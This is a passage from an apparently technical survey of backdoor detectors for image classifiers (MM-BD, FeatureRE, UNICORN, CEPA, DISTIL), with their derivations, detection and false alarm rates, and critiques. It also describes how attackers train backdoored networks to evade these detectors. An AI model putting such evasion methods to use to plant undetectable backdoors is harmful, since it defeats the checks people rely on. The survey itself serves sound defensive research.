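3. Do this from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin as r_c. Repeat for every class.
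4. Compute the order-statistic p-value of the largest r_c, with a Gamma distribution fitted to the others. If it is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name that class as the target.

A single run may stop at a local maximum, so the method uses several starting points. Even the best of 30 runs can fall short of the global maximum.

Suppose the nine smaller margins in a ten-class network average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Under a Gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the method flags the network if its largest margin is above about 64. A largest margin of 62 has a p-value of about 0.10, so the method doesn't flag the network. It does flag the network at 70, where the p-value is about 0.0015.

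The search starts from noise, so it doesn't depend on the number of source classes, though that number still affects the detection rate somewhat. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, which used five triggers, MM-BD detected an average of 98 percent of backdoored networks when all nine other classes were sources and 85 percent when only one was. The test took 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network and a little over eight minutes for a network with 200 classes, less time than any of the trigger-inversion methods that Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran for comparison.

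### Why a backdoor should enlarge the margin

MM-BD is based on the idea that a backdoored network overfits to its trigger. The ordinary features of a class vary a lot. Images of birds, for example, show different species from different angles and in different light. But the trigger is the same or nearly the same in every poisoned image, and the network has to learn to follow it even when the rest of the image clearly shows another class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that this repetition makes neurons that favor the target class abnormally active, which raises that class's logit, and also suppresses the logits of all other classes. Both effects widen the margin.

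The MM-BD paper illustrates this with a small network that classifies points in a plane into three classes, using 500 training points per class. Adding 10 poisoned points produced a backdoor with an attack success rate of 92 percent, and adding 100 raised it to 99 percent. In both cases the target class could reach a much larger margin than the other two, and the gap was more obvious with 100 poisoned points.

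MM-BD demonstrates the suppression on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor for the class "deer". A search for the input with the highest deer logit ignored the other classes, but their logits were still well below those of a clean network after the same search. A detector that measured only the target's logit would miss this part of the effect.

Maximizing the logit alone also causes false alarms. In a clean network with 200 classes, an input that maximized the logit for "plunger" also had a large logit for "drumstick", presumably because the objects look alike. The resulting margin was small. If many classes have a similar class like this, a class without one looks like an outlier even though nobody attacked it. Maximizing the margin instead avoids this by moving the search away from features that similar classes share.

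Training with differential privacy further tests the explanation. It limits how much any one training image can influence the network and adds noise, so it should reduce overfitting. In five networks trained this way, the margins of all classes shrank considerably, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoors because the target class's margin only has to be large relative to the others. However, accuracy on clean images was just 58 percent, so few people would want to use these networks.

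### What the linear model proves

Wang, Xiang and colleagues support the explanation with a derivation for a linear model, in which each logit, g_c(x) = w_c · x, is a weighted sum of the pixels. They assume the model assigns every training image, including the poisoned ones, to its labeled class with a margin of at least τ.

Let x_s be a clean image from source class s. The attacker adds the trigger v to it and labels the result as target class t. The poisoned and clean images then satisfy

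w_t · (x_s + v) − w_s · (x_s + v) ≥ τ

w_s · x_s − w_t · x_s ≥ τ

When the two inequalities are added, the terms with x_s cancel:

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to overcome the source class's lead of at least τ and then give the target a lead of at least τ. If τ is 5, the trigger alone favors the target over the source by at least 10, whereas the assumption guarantees a lead of only 5 for an ordinary training image.

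This falls far short of proving that the target class will stand out. The derivation assumes an additive trigger, but a patch changes each image by a different amount, m ⊙ (u − x_s), so the inequality has no single v to apply to. The result also compares the target only with source classes, while the margin depends on the highest logit among all other classes. The bound of 2τ therefore covers the full margin only if every other class is a source. In a one-to-one attack, some third class could have a higher logit on v than the target does.

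The most serious gap is the lack of an upper bound on the margin for clean classes. The value τ is a minimum over training images, and a search over all possible inputs may find a far larger margin for any class. The same algebra gives 2τ even in a model without a backdoor, because subtracting a clean image of class s from a clean image of class c leaves a difference that favors c over s by at least 2τ. This difference usually contains negative pixel values, so it isn't a permitted image, but it shows that the factor of two comes from crossing from one class to another, not from a repeated trigger.

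The chessboard trigger in these experiments brightens pixels by only 3/255, and it was the hardest multi-source trigger for MM-BD on all three datasets with several triggers. On German traffic signs, MM-BD detected it in 73 percent of networks. A linear model would instead suggest that faint triggers are easy to detect, because the search could make the chessboard up to 85 times brighter, and its advantage over the source class would grow in proportion. The claim that a large margin reveals any kind of backdoor therefore rests on experiments rather than on the linear model.

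### Weak backdoors and unusual triggers

Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect an abnormal margin only if the attack has a high ASR. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a clean-label attack, poisoning more images from one group of ten networks to the next. They also tested two attacks in which the pixel changes differ from image to image:

| Attack | ASR | Networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 11% | 1 of 10 |
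| Clean-label | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Sample-specific ("input-aware") | 99% | 8 of 10 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96% | 10 of 10 |

MM-BD effectively missed the weakest backdoor, since one detection in ten is no better than its false alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 networks. This matters little in practice, because that backdoor hardly works. It is more concerning that MM-BD failed to flag four networks in the group where the trigger worked on about 65 percent of images.

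The results for warping and sample-specific triggers are the best evidence that the method doesn't depend on a fixed pixel pattern. Both attacks train the network in a way intended to hinder trigger inversion. In the sample-specific attack, for example, a generator learns to produce triggers that each work on only one image. However, the attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training data in both attacks, which gives the network many examples to overfit to.

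### Strong backdoors from few poisoned images

In the clean-label experiment, the ASR and the number of poisoned images rose together, so either could explain the better detection. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) later largely separated the two in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* by poisoning only as many images as they needed for an ASR of roughly 90 percent. Miller and Kesidis also worked on MM-BD, so this isn't an independent test, but its results are much less favorable to the method. The table shows the results for one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. Each detection rate comes from ten networks, with five runs per network because the starting images are random. The last column is for a modified version of MM-BD.

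| Trigger | ASR | MM-BD | Modified MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% | 66% | 96% |
| One brightened pixel | 93% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 91% | 52% | 84% |
| Chessboard | 91% | 32% | 78% |
| Sample-specific | 87% | 10% | 48% |
| Warping | 91% | 0% | 20% |
| Reduced color depth | 100% | 0% | 36% |

A high ASR does not ensure that MM-BD will detect a backdoor. The trigger that reduces an image's color depth worked every time, but MM-BD detected none of these backdoors, even when all other classes were source classes. In that setting, its detection rate for warping rose to 90 percent.

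Much of this fits the overfitting explanation. For the single-source chessboard, the original experiments used 2,000 poisoned images and the later ones 100, and the detection rate fell from 87 to 32 percent. For the patch, the number of poisoned images fell from 500 to 50 and the detection rate from 90 to 66 percent. The blended patch fits less well, because its detection rate fell from 87 to 52 percent even though both studies used 1,000 poisoned images. The reason is unclear, since the later networks had a somewhat lower ASR and trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 60, and ten networks is a small sample.

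When Yang, Miller and Kesidis trained networks to respond to the trigger only on images from the intended source class, MM-BD's detection rate fell further, from 66 to 40 percent for the patch and from 32 percent to zero for the chessboard. MM-BD's success against single-source attacks may therefore depend partly on collateral damage, as Neural Cleanse's did.

MM-BD can miss backdoors and raise false alarms because a class's ordinary features also affect its largest margin. A clean class reaches its largest margin through these features alone, while the target class can also use the trigger. If the trigger contributes little, the target's margin doesn't stand out. If a clean class has unusually distinctive features, its margin can look suspicious or hide the target's.

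A modified version of MM-BD discourages the search from using ordinary features. It needs ten clean images per class to learn a mask that selects the internal features the network uses to recognize that class. During the search, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the similarity between the candidate input's features and these masked features. Any large margin that remains is more likely to come from a trigger.

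For a linear model, this approach provides the limit on clean classes that the 2τ argument lacks. If the weights of a clean class are a weighted sum of its own training images, any input orthogonal to all these images has a logit of exactly zero for that class. The weights of the target class also include a poisoned image, so some inputs orthogonal to the class's clean images still have a positive logit. The assumption about the weights is strong, because common training rules also subtract images of other classes. In experiments on real networks, the modification raised every detection rate in the table and increased the share of clean runs that passed from 86 to 96 percent. However, the defender now needs clean images, which MM-BD was designed to do without.

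Two results from other work suggest limits to the original test. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a clean-label attack, found no distinctive margin for the target class on either of two datasets. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls training and knows the test can produce a network that passes it, though this reduces accuracy somewhat and takes more computing time.

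### False alarms

At a threshold of 0.05, MM-BD should raise a false alarm on about one clean network in 20. On CIFAR-10, it flagged four of 30, or 13.3 percent. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the excess to the fact that only nine margins are available for fitting the distribution. They also report how the rates change with the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
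| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

The 11.3 percent in the first row may be a misprint, because it doesn't match the four false alarms in 30 networks, or any other whole number out of 30. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed all the false alarms but also lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points. That seems worthwhile for a user who checks many models, most of them clean. But if the result comes from 30 clean networks, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 10 percent.

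Having more classes should help MM-BD by giving it more margins to fit, but it also makes it more likely that one class has unusually distinctive features. MM-BD raised no false alarms on 30 clean networks trained on CIFAR-100 or on ten trained on a 200-class dataset. However, Yang, Miller and Kesidis found false alarms in 22 percent of runs on networks with 40 classes and in 24 percent on traffic-sign networks with 43.

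Unequal class sizes can also cause errors, because a network can become overconfident about a class with far more training images than the others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this by training clean networks on 1,000 images of each CIFAR-10 class except trucks, for which they used more. MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but flagged the clean networks as backdoored when the imbalance was severe. The researchers suspect that uneven class sizes also explain the false alarms in three of 30 networks trained on the traffic-sign data.

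Poisoning also enlarges the target class, but a backdoor can produce a large margin without this imbalance. MM-BD gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a backdoored network trained on a poisoned dataset with exactly 4,000 images per class.

An extreme margin can also occur without a backdoor. A clean network trained with an added term that rewarded a large margin for one class had an ordinary accuracy of 91.4 percent and no trigger, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. An honest developer would have little reason to train a network this way, but a defender with only the finished model can't easily tell such a network from a backdoored one. The same difficulty arises with natural Trojans.

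### Attacks with many targets

Like Neural Cleanse, MM-BD needs most classes to be clean. If two classes are targets, it sets aside only the larger of their margins and includes the other in the distribution meant to describe clean classes. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so there are no clean classes.

Even in all-to-all attacks, the margins differ between attacked and clean classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with these attacks, using a separate patch for each pair of classes, and compared their margins with those from ten clean networks. The area under the detection curve, measured up to a false positive rate of 0.25, was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, so a single threshold on the margin could separate attacked from clean classes almost perfectly. But choosing that threshold requires clean networks for the same task, which a defender usually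 lacks.

### Other inputs and other architectures

Gradient ascent needs inputs that can change in small steps, as sound recordings can. When the trigger replaced 40 of the 8,000 values in a recording of a spoken command, MM-BD correctly classified all ten backdoored and all ten clean networks.

MM-BD did worse on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. The trigger was a small cluster of added points, which could represent a ball that a pedestrian is carrying. MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoored networks but also flagged two of ten clean ones, so an alarm was only 3.5 times as likely for a backdoored network as for a clean one. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud networks often have trigger-like weaknesses too. Text poses a more basic problem, because gradient ascent relies on small steps and there is no small step from one word to another.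 The researchers propose using another search method, such as a genetic algorithm, but don't test this.

The architecture of an image classifier also makes a large difference. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, tested MM-BD on networks with patch triggers, as a point of comparison for their own detector. They report the AUC:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
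| SENet18 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Three vision transformers | not tested | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The ResNet18 result on CIFAR-10 agrees with the original experiments, which used the same architecture and dataset. But the AUC for EfficientNetB0 on CIFAR-10 and for the transformers is about the same as random guessing. Weak attacks are unlikely to explain the poor results on ImageNet, where the average ASR was 96 percent. The transformers started from pre-trained weights, so the cause may be their training rather than their architecture.

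Yang, Luo and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method does better than MM-BD. But their choice of a patch attack didn't put MM-BD at a disadvantage, since patches were among the triggers it detected most reliably in its original tests. A passing result on a transformer therefore gives little reassurance.

### An alarm without a trigger

MM-BD identifies a suspected target class, but it doesn't identify a source class or recover a trigger. Its search for the largest margin starts from noise and produces a complete image, which may combine trigger-like patterns with ordinary features of the class, so the defender can't simply add it to a clean image to see whether the prediction changes.

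Because MM-BD doesn't reconstruct the trigger, its alarms are harder to investigate than those from Neural Cleanse. The user gets only a p-value and the name of a class, and uneven training data can produce the same result without a backdoor. To repair the model, Wang, Xiang and colleagues propose limiting each neuron's activation, which requires a few clean images but not the trigger.

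## FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA: searching for the trigger in internal features

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED can show roughly what a trigger looks like, but only if their formulas can imitate how the attacker added it to the image. MM-BD needs no such formula, but it doesn't recover the trigger. FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA are attempts to combine the two advantages. They still search for a trigger by optimization, but they let the change to the pixels differ from image to image and mainly constrain its effect on the network's internal features.

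FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA all rely on the idea that a working backdoor must have a similar effect on different images at some layer of the network. A warp or a color filter changes each image differently, but the network still outputs the same class, so the effects must become similar by the logits at the latest. If they become similar earlier, a defender can search for the shared effect instead of a shared pixel pattern.

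### FeatureRE: a few features with fixed values

Wang, Mei and colleagues introduced FeatureRE in 2022. They assume that a trigger sets a small group of internal features to nearly fixed values, and that the network then outputs the target class whatever the other features are. Suppose a layer has four features and the trigger sets the last one to about 6. A cat image with the features (0.3, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1) then becomes (0.3, 1.2, 0.8, 6), and a ship image with the features (2.1, 0.4, 0, 0.2) becomes (2.1, 0.4, 0, 6). The network assigns both to the target class because of the 6. In general, the triggered images lie in the set

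H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ u}

where a holds all the features at the layer, the mask m selects the ones that belong to the trigger, and u holds their values. Wang, Mei and colleagues call H a hyperplane. Strictly speaking, this is correct only if the mask selects a single feature. With more, H is a flat region of lower dimension, but the search works in the same way.

They support the assumption with plots from CIFAR-10 networks that they had attacked in six ways. Using triggered images, they picked the 3 percent of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and plotted the overall size of these neurons' activations. The values were similar for most triggered images but not for clean ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the neurons for their role in the backdoor, so some separation was likely. Two images can also have the same overall activation even if the individual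 neurons have different values.

To search for H, FeatureRE splits the network at one layer, by default the last convolutional layer. The part before the split, A, computes features from an image, and the part after it, B, computes the output from those features. An additional neural network F, of a type called a U-Net, takes an image and produces an altered version of it. For each pair of source class and target class t, the method minimizes

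ℓ(t, B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ u))

over F and m, where u is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the altered clean images. The argument of B is Neural Cleanse's mask formula, applied to features instead of pixels. Three limits constrain the search:

- The altered images must stay close to the originals, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after preprocessing.
- The selected features must have nearly the same values in all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
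- The mask may cover at most 5 percent of the features.

FeatureRE can't set feature values freely, because the network F has to produce them by slightly altering real images. Without this constraint, the search would be too easy, since even a clean network has features near its output that, if set high enough, would make it classify any image as a bird.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if replacing the masked features makes the network assign more than 80 percent of the source images to the target class. It doesn't compare classes with each other, so it doesn't need most classes to be clean. This is an advantage over the outlier tests in Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, which fail against all-to-all attacks. FeatureRE detected nine of ten networks with an all-to-all attack and raised one false alarm on ten clean networks.

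Without a comparison between classes, however, the result depends on whether the three limits suit the network. When Wang, Mei and colleagues loosened the limit on pixel changes from 0.05 to 0.35, FeatureRE detected all 20 backdoored networks instead of 18, but false alarms rose from zero to three among 20 clean networks. They consider the method insensitive to these settings because its accuracy never fell below 90 percent. But a defender with a different kind of network has no clean examples to check whether the same limits still work.

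### FeatureRE's results and the attack designed against it

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored networks for each trigger and ten clean images per class for the defender. K-Arm, like ABS, is an earlier inversion method. The table gives the number of backdoored networks that each method detected:

| Trigger | FeatureRE | ABS | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Color filter | 18 | 13 | 0 |
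| Warping | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| Sample-specific | 19 | 3 | 2 |

FeatureRE also flagged one of 20 clean networks in each comparison, while ABS and K-Arm flagged none. This drawback is small compared with its advantage on the last three triggers. The difference is especially clear with K-Arm, which found every patch but no filters.

The tests on other datasets used fewer networks. FeatureRE detected the warping trigger in nine of ten networks trained on handwritten digits and eight of ten trained on traffic signs. It also found sample-specific triggers in four of five networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, but with only five networks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 99 percent.

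Wang, Mei and colleagues then designed an attack against their own method. They added a term to the training objective meant to stop the trigger's features from working independently of the rest of the image. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98 to 65 percent. If half the networks were clean and FeatureRE still raised a false alarm on one in 20 of those, it detected only about 35 percent of the backdoored ones.

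The attack lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.3 to 87.4 percent and the ASR from almost 100 to 93.7 percent. Wang, Mei and colleagues think these drops confirm that a good backdoor needs independent features. However, a user who receives only the finished model can't easily know that its accuracy should have been higher, and a trigger that works 94 percent of the time is still dangerous.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, make a related criticism of methods that search for a mask over internal features. They find that these methods require a lot of computation and rely too heavily on backdoor features being easy to distinguish from ordinary ones. An attacker can make the search harder by making the two kinds of feature more alike, as the adaptive attack on FeatureRE did.

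### UNICORN: a space in which the trigger is a patch

FeatureRE lets a neural network alter the image in any way that keeps it close to the original. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, give this alteration a definite structure. They assume that every trigger is a masked patch once the image has been converted into a suitable form:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ u)

The function φ converts the pixels into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts them back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the ordinary patch formula.

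A filter that gives every pixel the same color saturation is a simple example. A reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) has a saturation of 0.5. Lowering this to 0.25 without changing hue or brightness gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), so green and blue rise by 0.2. For a darker pixel of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), the same filter gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), a rise of only 0.1. No fixed pattern added to the pixels can therefore reproduce the filter on every image. But if φ describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness, the filter replaces every saturation value with 0.25, as a patch replaces pixel values.

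UNICORN doesn't know φ in advance. It approximates φ with one neural network, P, and φ⁻¹ with another, Q, and searches for both together with the mask and the pattern. The paper sorts the triggers in its experiments by the space in which they are simple:

| Space | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Patch, blending, a pattern of waves |
| Signal | Three photo filters (1977, Kelvin and Moon) |
| Features | Warping |
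| Numerical values | Reduced color depth |

The formula can't represent all of these triggers exactly. With a binary mask, applying the trigger twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the masked values already equal u. Patches and reduced color depth behave this way, but a second warp bends the image further, and adding the wave pattern again makes it stronger. UNICORN can therefore only approximate warps and wave patterns with a binary mask, though an approximation may be good enough to expose the backdoor.

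A more serious difficulty is that two neural networks can represent a vast range of transformations. Some of them will make a network misclassify images even if nobody attacked it. Wang, Mei and colleagues recognize that a search for misclassification alone would find general transformations that have nothing to do with the backdoor. They therefore minimize the classification loss ℓ(t, f(x′)) under four constraints:

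- Converting an image with P and back with Q must return nearly the same image.
- The mask must be small in the converted space.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original, according to a standard measure of visual similarity called SSIM.
- The trigger's internal features must determine the output regardless of the other features.

The last constraint resembles FeatureRE's assumption. UNICORN takes up to 10 percent of the internal features from the triggered image and the rest from a different clean image, and requires the remaining layers to output the target class for this mixture. An adversarial change that only pushes each image over the nearest class boundary should fail this requirement, because it relies on the other features of that image.

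The experiments tested the eight triggers in the table on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using nine network models. The recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.6 percent. This measures how well the search reproduces an existing backdoor. It doesn't show how often the search would find a working trigger in a clean network, so it can't replace a false alarm rate.

A later comparison by Yang, Miller and Kesidis suggests that false alarms are a problem. UNICORN produced many more than the modified detectors the researchers proposed. It had originally detected 95 percent of backdoors with patch triggers when the attacker poisoned 5 percent of the training data, but it detected only 54 percent in their test with 0.1 percent poisoned.

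BTI-DBF, a 2024 method that learns to separate an image's ordinary content from possible trigger features, fell from 100 to 72 percent under the same change. Like MM-BD, both methods find a backdoor more easily when the attacker uses many poisoned images. A clean-label attack can also defeat this kind of inversion. In *Checkerboard*, BTI-DBF failed to recover the trigger on either of two datasets.

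### CEPA: a different change to each image and a common shift inside

CEPA, which Li and colleagues first described in 2024, gives each clean image x its own change δ_x, without using a trigger-generating network or a mask. It searches for a set of changes that all shift the internal features in the same direction and by the same amount. For example, a patch brightens a dark image more than a light one, but it may shift the internal features in much the same way in both cases.

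Li and colleagues expect the shift to be additive because later layers compute weighted sums of the features they receive. They also expect it to be large, based on MM-BD's hypothesis that a network overfits to its trigger. CEPA therefore assumes a large, nearly constant shift in the features instead of a fixed pixel pattern.

Let A(x) again be the features at the chosen layer, and let d_x = A(x + δ_x) − A(x) be the shift that the change δ_x causes. For target class t and n clean images, CEPA minimizes

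(1/n) Σ [ −log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ‖d_x − μ‖² ]

The first term is small when the network gives class t a high probability. The second is small when each image's shift is close to the common shift μ. The weight λ balances the two.

For given image changes, the best μ has a simple formula. The derivative of Σ‖d_x − μ‖² with respect to μ is −2 Σ(d_x − μ), and this is zero when μ is the mean of the individual shifts:

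μ = (1/n) Σ d_x

The algorithm therefore alternates between adjusting each δ_x slightly to reduce the objective, clipping the pixel values as it does so, and recalculating μ as the mean. As in PT-RED, all the changes start at zero. In the experiments, the algorithm increased λ by a factor of 1.5 when more than 90 percent of the images had changed class for five steps in a row, and decreased it by the same factor when fewer had. It stopped once the average size of the changes had not shrunk for 50 steps while more than 90 percent of the images were still in the target class.

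CEPA then measures the spread of the shifts around their mean, relative to the size of the mean:

σ/‖μ‖, where σ = √((1/n) Σ‖d_x − μ‖²)

Dividing by the size is necessary because small shifts have a small spread even when they point in different directions. The ratio should be unusually small for the attacker's target class. Here is an example with two features and three images per class:

| Class | Shifts of the three images | Mean μ | σ | σ/‖μ‖ |
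|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor target | (10, 1), (9, 0), (11, −1) | (10, 0) | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| Clean class | (3, 1), (−1, 2), (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The shifts for the backdoor target are nearly the same, while those for the clean class mostly cancel out, as expected if each image needs its own adversarial change.

The generalized version of PT-RED also adds a common shift to features inside the network, but there may be no image that produces the shifted features. CEPA considers only shifts that a permitted change to the image can cause. It also lets the shift vary slightly between images, whereas PT-RED adds the same shift to all of them.

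### What CEPA found in eight networks

The May 2024 version of the paper covers eight networks. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested four backdoored networks, one for each trigger, and one clean network. On CIFAR-100, they tested one backdoored network and one clean one. The eighth network had a backdoor designed to evade CEPA. These experiments can show that the method is able to work on several kinds of triggers, but eight networks are far too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

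For each CIFAR-10 network, the paper reports MAD anomaly scores, with the usual cut-off of 2, for two statistics at two layers:

| Layer and statistic | Patch | Warping | Chessboard | Blending | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, size of shift | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, spread relative to size | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, size of shift | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
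| Layer 13, spread relative to size | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, the size of the shift separates the clean network from all four backdoored ones by a wide margin. The ratio also separates them, but less clearly, since the network with the blended trigger scores only 2.25. At layer 13, CEPA fails to detect the chessboard trigger on either statistic, and the clean network's ratio is 2.02, higher than that of the network with the blended trigger.

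A defender doesn't know beforehand that layer 5 is the better choice. Li and colleagues recommend running CEPA on several layers and reporting a backdoor if, for example, any score reaches 2. That rule would misclassify the clean network in their table as backdoored. They call its score "borderline" but also write that it produced no false positives, which is true only at layer 5.

Taking the highest of several scores makes false alarms more likely. Under the idealized assumptions that give a clean ten-class network a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, checking four independent statistics would raise that chance to about 60 percent. The four statistics here are related, so the real figure is probably lower, but the cut-off still has to rise with the number of checks. Any cut-off between 2.02 and 7.11 on the highest score would classify all five networks in this table correctly, but only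 one of them is clean, which is too few to choose a cut-off within that range.

The choice of layer mattered even more on CIFAR-100. For a VGG-16 network with a patch trigger, the size of the shift scored 28.44 at layer 5 and 0.52 at layer 10, while the ratio fell from 14.03 to 0.51. Li and colleagues explain that layers too near the input haven't formed a suitable representation of the trigger, while near the output the target class's own logit dominates. Any change that makes a network classify images as trucks will shift the last features toward "truck", whether or not the network has a backdoor, so a common shift there isn't evidence of one.

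FeatureRE showed the opposite pattern. When Wang, Mei and colleagues split the network at the last convolutional layer instead of the ninth layer, the method's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.5 to 94.8 percent. They argue that deeper layers separate the trigger's features from the others more completely. This helps a method that looks for a few independent features, but may not help one that compares the shifts of different classes. Nobody has shown that every backdoor becomes simple at the same layer.

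### Does the recovered shift belong to the backdoor?

Li and colleagues also checked whether the common shift carries over to new images. For each new image, they searched for a pixel change that moves its features by μ, then recorded how often the network assigned the changed image to the target class:

| Trigger | Original trigger | Changes found during the search | Changes computed from μ for new images |
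|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.7% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| Blending | 91.5% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Warping | 97.3% | 96.7% | 81.1% |
| Chessboard | 96.9% | 91.1% | 93.3% |

The shifts transfer well, even for warping, but the paper gives no transfer figures for the unattacked classes, and the search for the new changes didn't penalize their size. A shift toward the ordinary features of trucks might also transfer between images. Without a comparison to the unattacked classes, the high percentages don't show that μ is specific to the backdoor.

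Li and colleagues provide some better evidence that the internal features reveal more than the pixels. They measured the cosine similarity of the recovered pixel changes across images. This similarity didn't clearly distinguish the target class for either the patch or the chessboard, even though the attacker had added the same chessboard to every image. The shift inside the network did distinguish it in both cases. CEPA's recovered patch looked different from the real one but was in the same place.

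The adaptive attack is a much weaker test than its result suggests. Li and colleagues trained a network to spread out the shifts that the trigger causes, which should make the ratio useless. CEPA still detected the backdoor, with an anomaly score of 46.36. But the attack spread out the shifts only in the next-to-last layer, and CEPA was applied to layer 5. CEPA also used the size of the shift, which the attack wasn't designed to reduce. The backdoor was also a poor one, since the attacker had to poison half the training data to reach an ASR of 75 percent, and clean accuracy was only 83 percent. An attacker who knew the full defense would target both statistics at every layer the defender might check.

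The 2025 conference paper *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* appears to describe the same method and claims that it compares favorably with a range of published defenses. The May 2024 version did not make this comparison on its own networks.

### The cost of the search and the criticism of UNICORN

CEPA took about two hours to check the CIFAR-10 network on a single graphics card, although training that network took about 20 minutes. Checking the CIFAR-100 network took about 40 hours, even with two clean images per class instead of ten. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe CEPA as scalable.

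CEPA's running time grows quickly with the number of classes because, for each possible target class, it optimizes a separate change to every clean image from the other classes. With K classes, the number of changes is K(K − 1) times the number of images per class. CIFAR-10 requires 900 changes and CIFAR-100 requires 19,800, a factor of 22, which is close to the twentyfold increase in time. At the same rate, a network with 1,000 classes would need about 4,000 hours with two images per class. Several graphics cards could share the work, but few people would do this for every model they download.

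Li and colleagues present CEPA as a simpler alternative to UNICORN, which they criticize for its two additional networks. UNICORN needs a pair of these networks for each possible target class, so a model with ten classes requires 20 networks. In a one-to-one attack, it might need a pair for each combination of source and target, or 180 networks. The criticism is sound, and it also applies to FeatureRE, which optimizes an image-altering network for every pair of classes. But CEPA's running times show that a search can be slow even without additional networks. Its main experiments tested attacks that used every other class as a source, so they don't show how well it finds a one-to-one backdoor.

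Their second objection is that UNICORN is no longer a post-training defense if the defender trains its additional networks on the model's original training set, which may contain poisoned images. This objection doesn't apply under UNICORN's stated assumptions. Wang, Mei and colleagues give the defender the finished model and a small set of correctly labeled clean images, as Li and colleagues do. A fairer concern is that a small set may not be enough to train two neural networks that work on new images.

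UNICORN limits the mask size, a restriction that CEPA avoids. For example, the chessboard trigger changes half of all pixels, so UNICORN would have to find a representation in which the trigger is compact. CEPA detected this trigger at layer 5.

To explain why UNICORN's recovered triggers had a higher ASR than CEPA's, Li and colleagues point out that the networks in UNICORN's tests were trained with 5 percent poisoned data and theirs with only 1.8 percent. That may account for part of the difference, but not for the 81.1 percent for warping, because they poisoned about 16 percent of their training set for that attack.

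### Could several simple searches do the same job?

Li and colleagues reject replacing one general method with an ensemble of specialized ones, because the possible trigger operations are unlimited. Such an ensemble could use Neural Cleanse for patches, PT-RED for additive patterns, and further searches for filters and warps.

An ensemble would not need a separate search for every possible operation, only some member that comes close enough to each trigger that works. One formula can cover infinitely many operations, as Neural Cleanse's does for every blending factor between 0 and 1. A search can also succeed with the wrong formula, as when Neural Cleanse found chessboard triggers that affected all nine source classes. Experiments would have to show whether a manageable number of searches is enough.

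The argument is much stronger if the attacker knows the defense. K-Arm found all 20 patches and none of the 20 filters, so an attacker who knew the defender used it would choose a filter. If the defender added a search for filters, the attacker would switch to something else. A larger ensemble also produces more false alarms. If five detectors each flagged 5 percent of clean networks independently, at least one of them would flag about 23 percent. CEPA has the same problem when it combines several layers and statistics.

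FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA cover many operations with one search, but an attacker can target their assumptions about internal features. The attack on FeatureRE did this while keeping a high ASR. Evading these defenses requires shaping the network's features during training, not just choosing a different trigger. An attacker who can only contribute poisoned images has much less control over those features.

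### DISTIL: letting an image generator limit the search

The more freely a method can change pixels, the more likely it is to find an adversarial change that would also fool a clean network. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) object that current inversion methods usually search the full pixel space and can't guarantee that a recovered trigger isn't just such a change.

DISTIL restricts the trigger search with a latent diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise in a compressed representation and removes the noise step by step. Unlike FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA, DISTIL requires no clean images, so it would be useful to someone who has downloaded a model but has no data to test it on.

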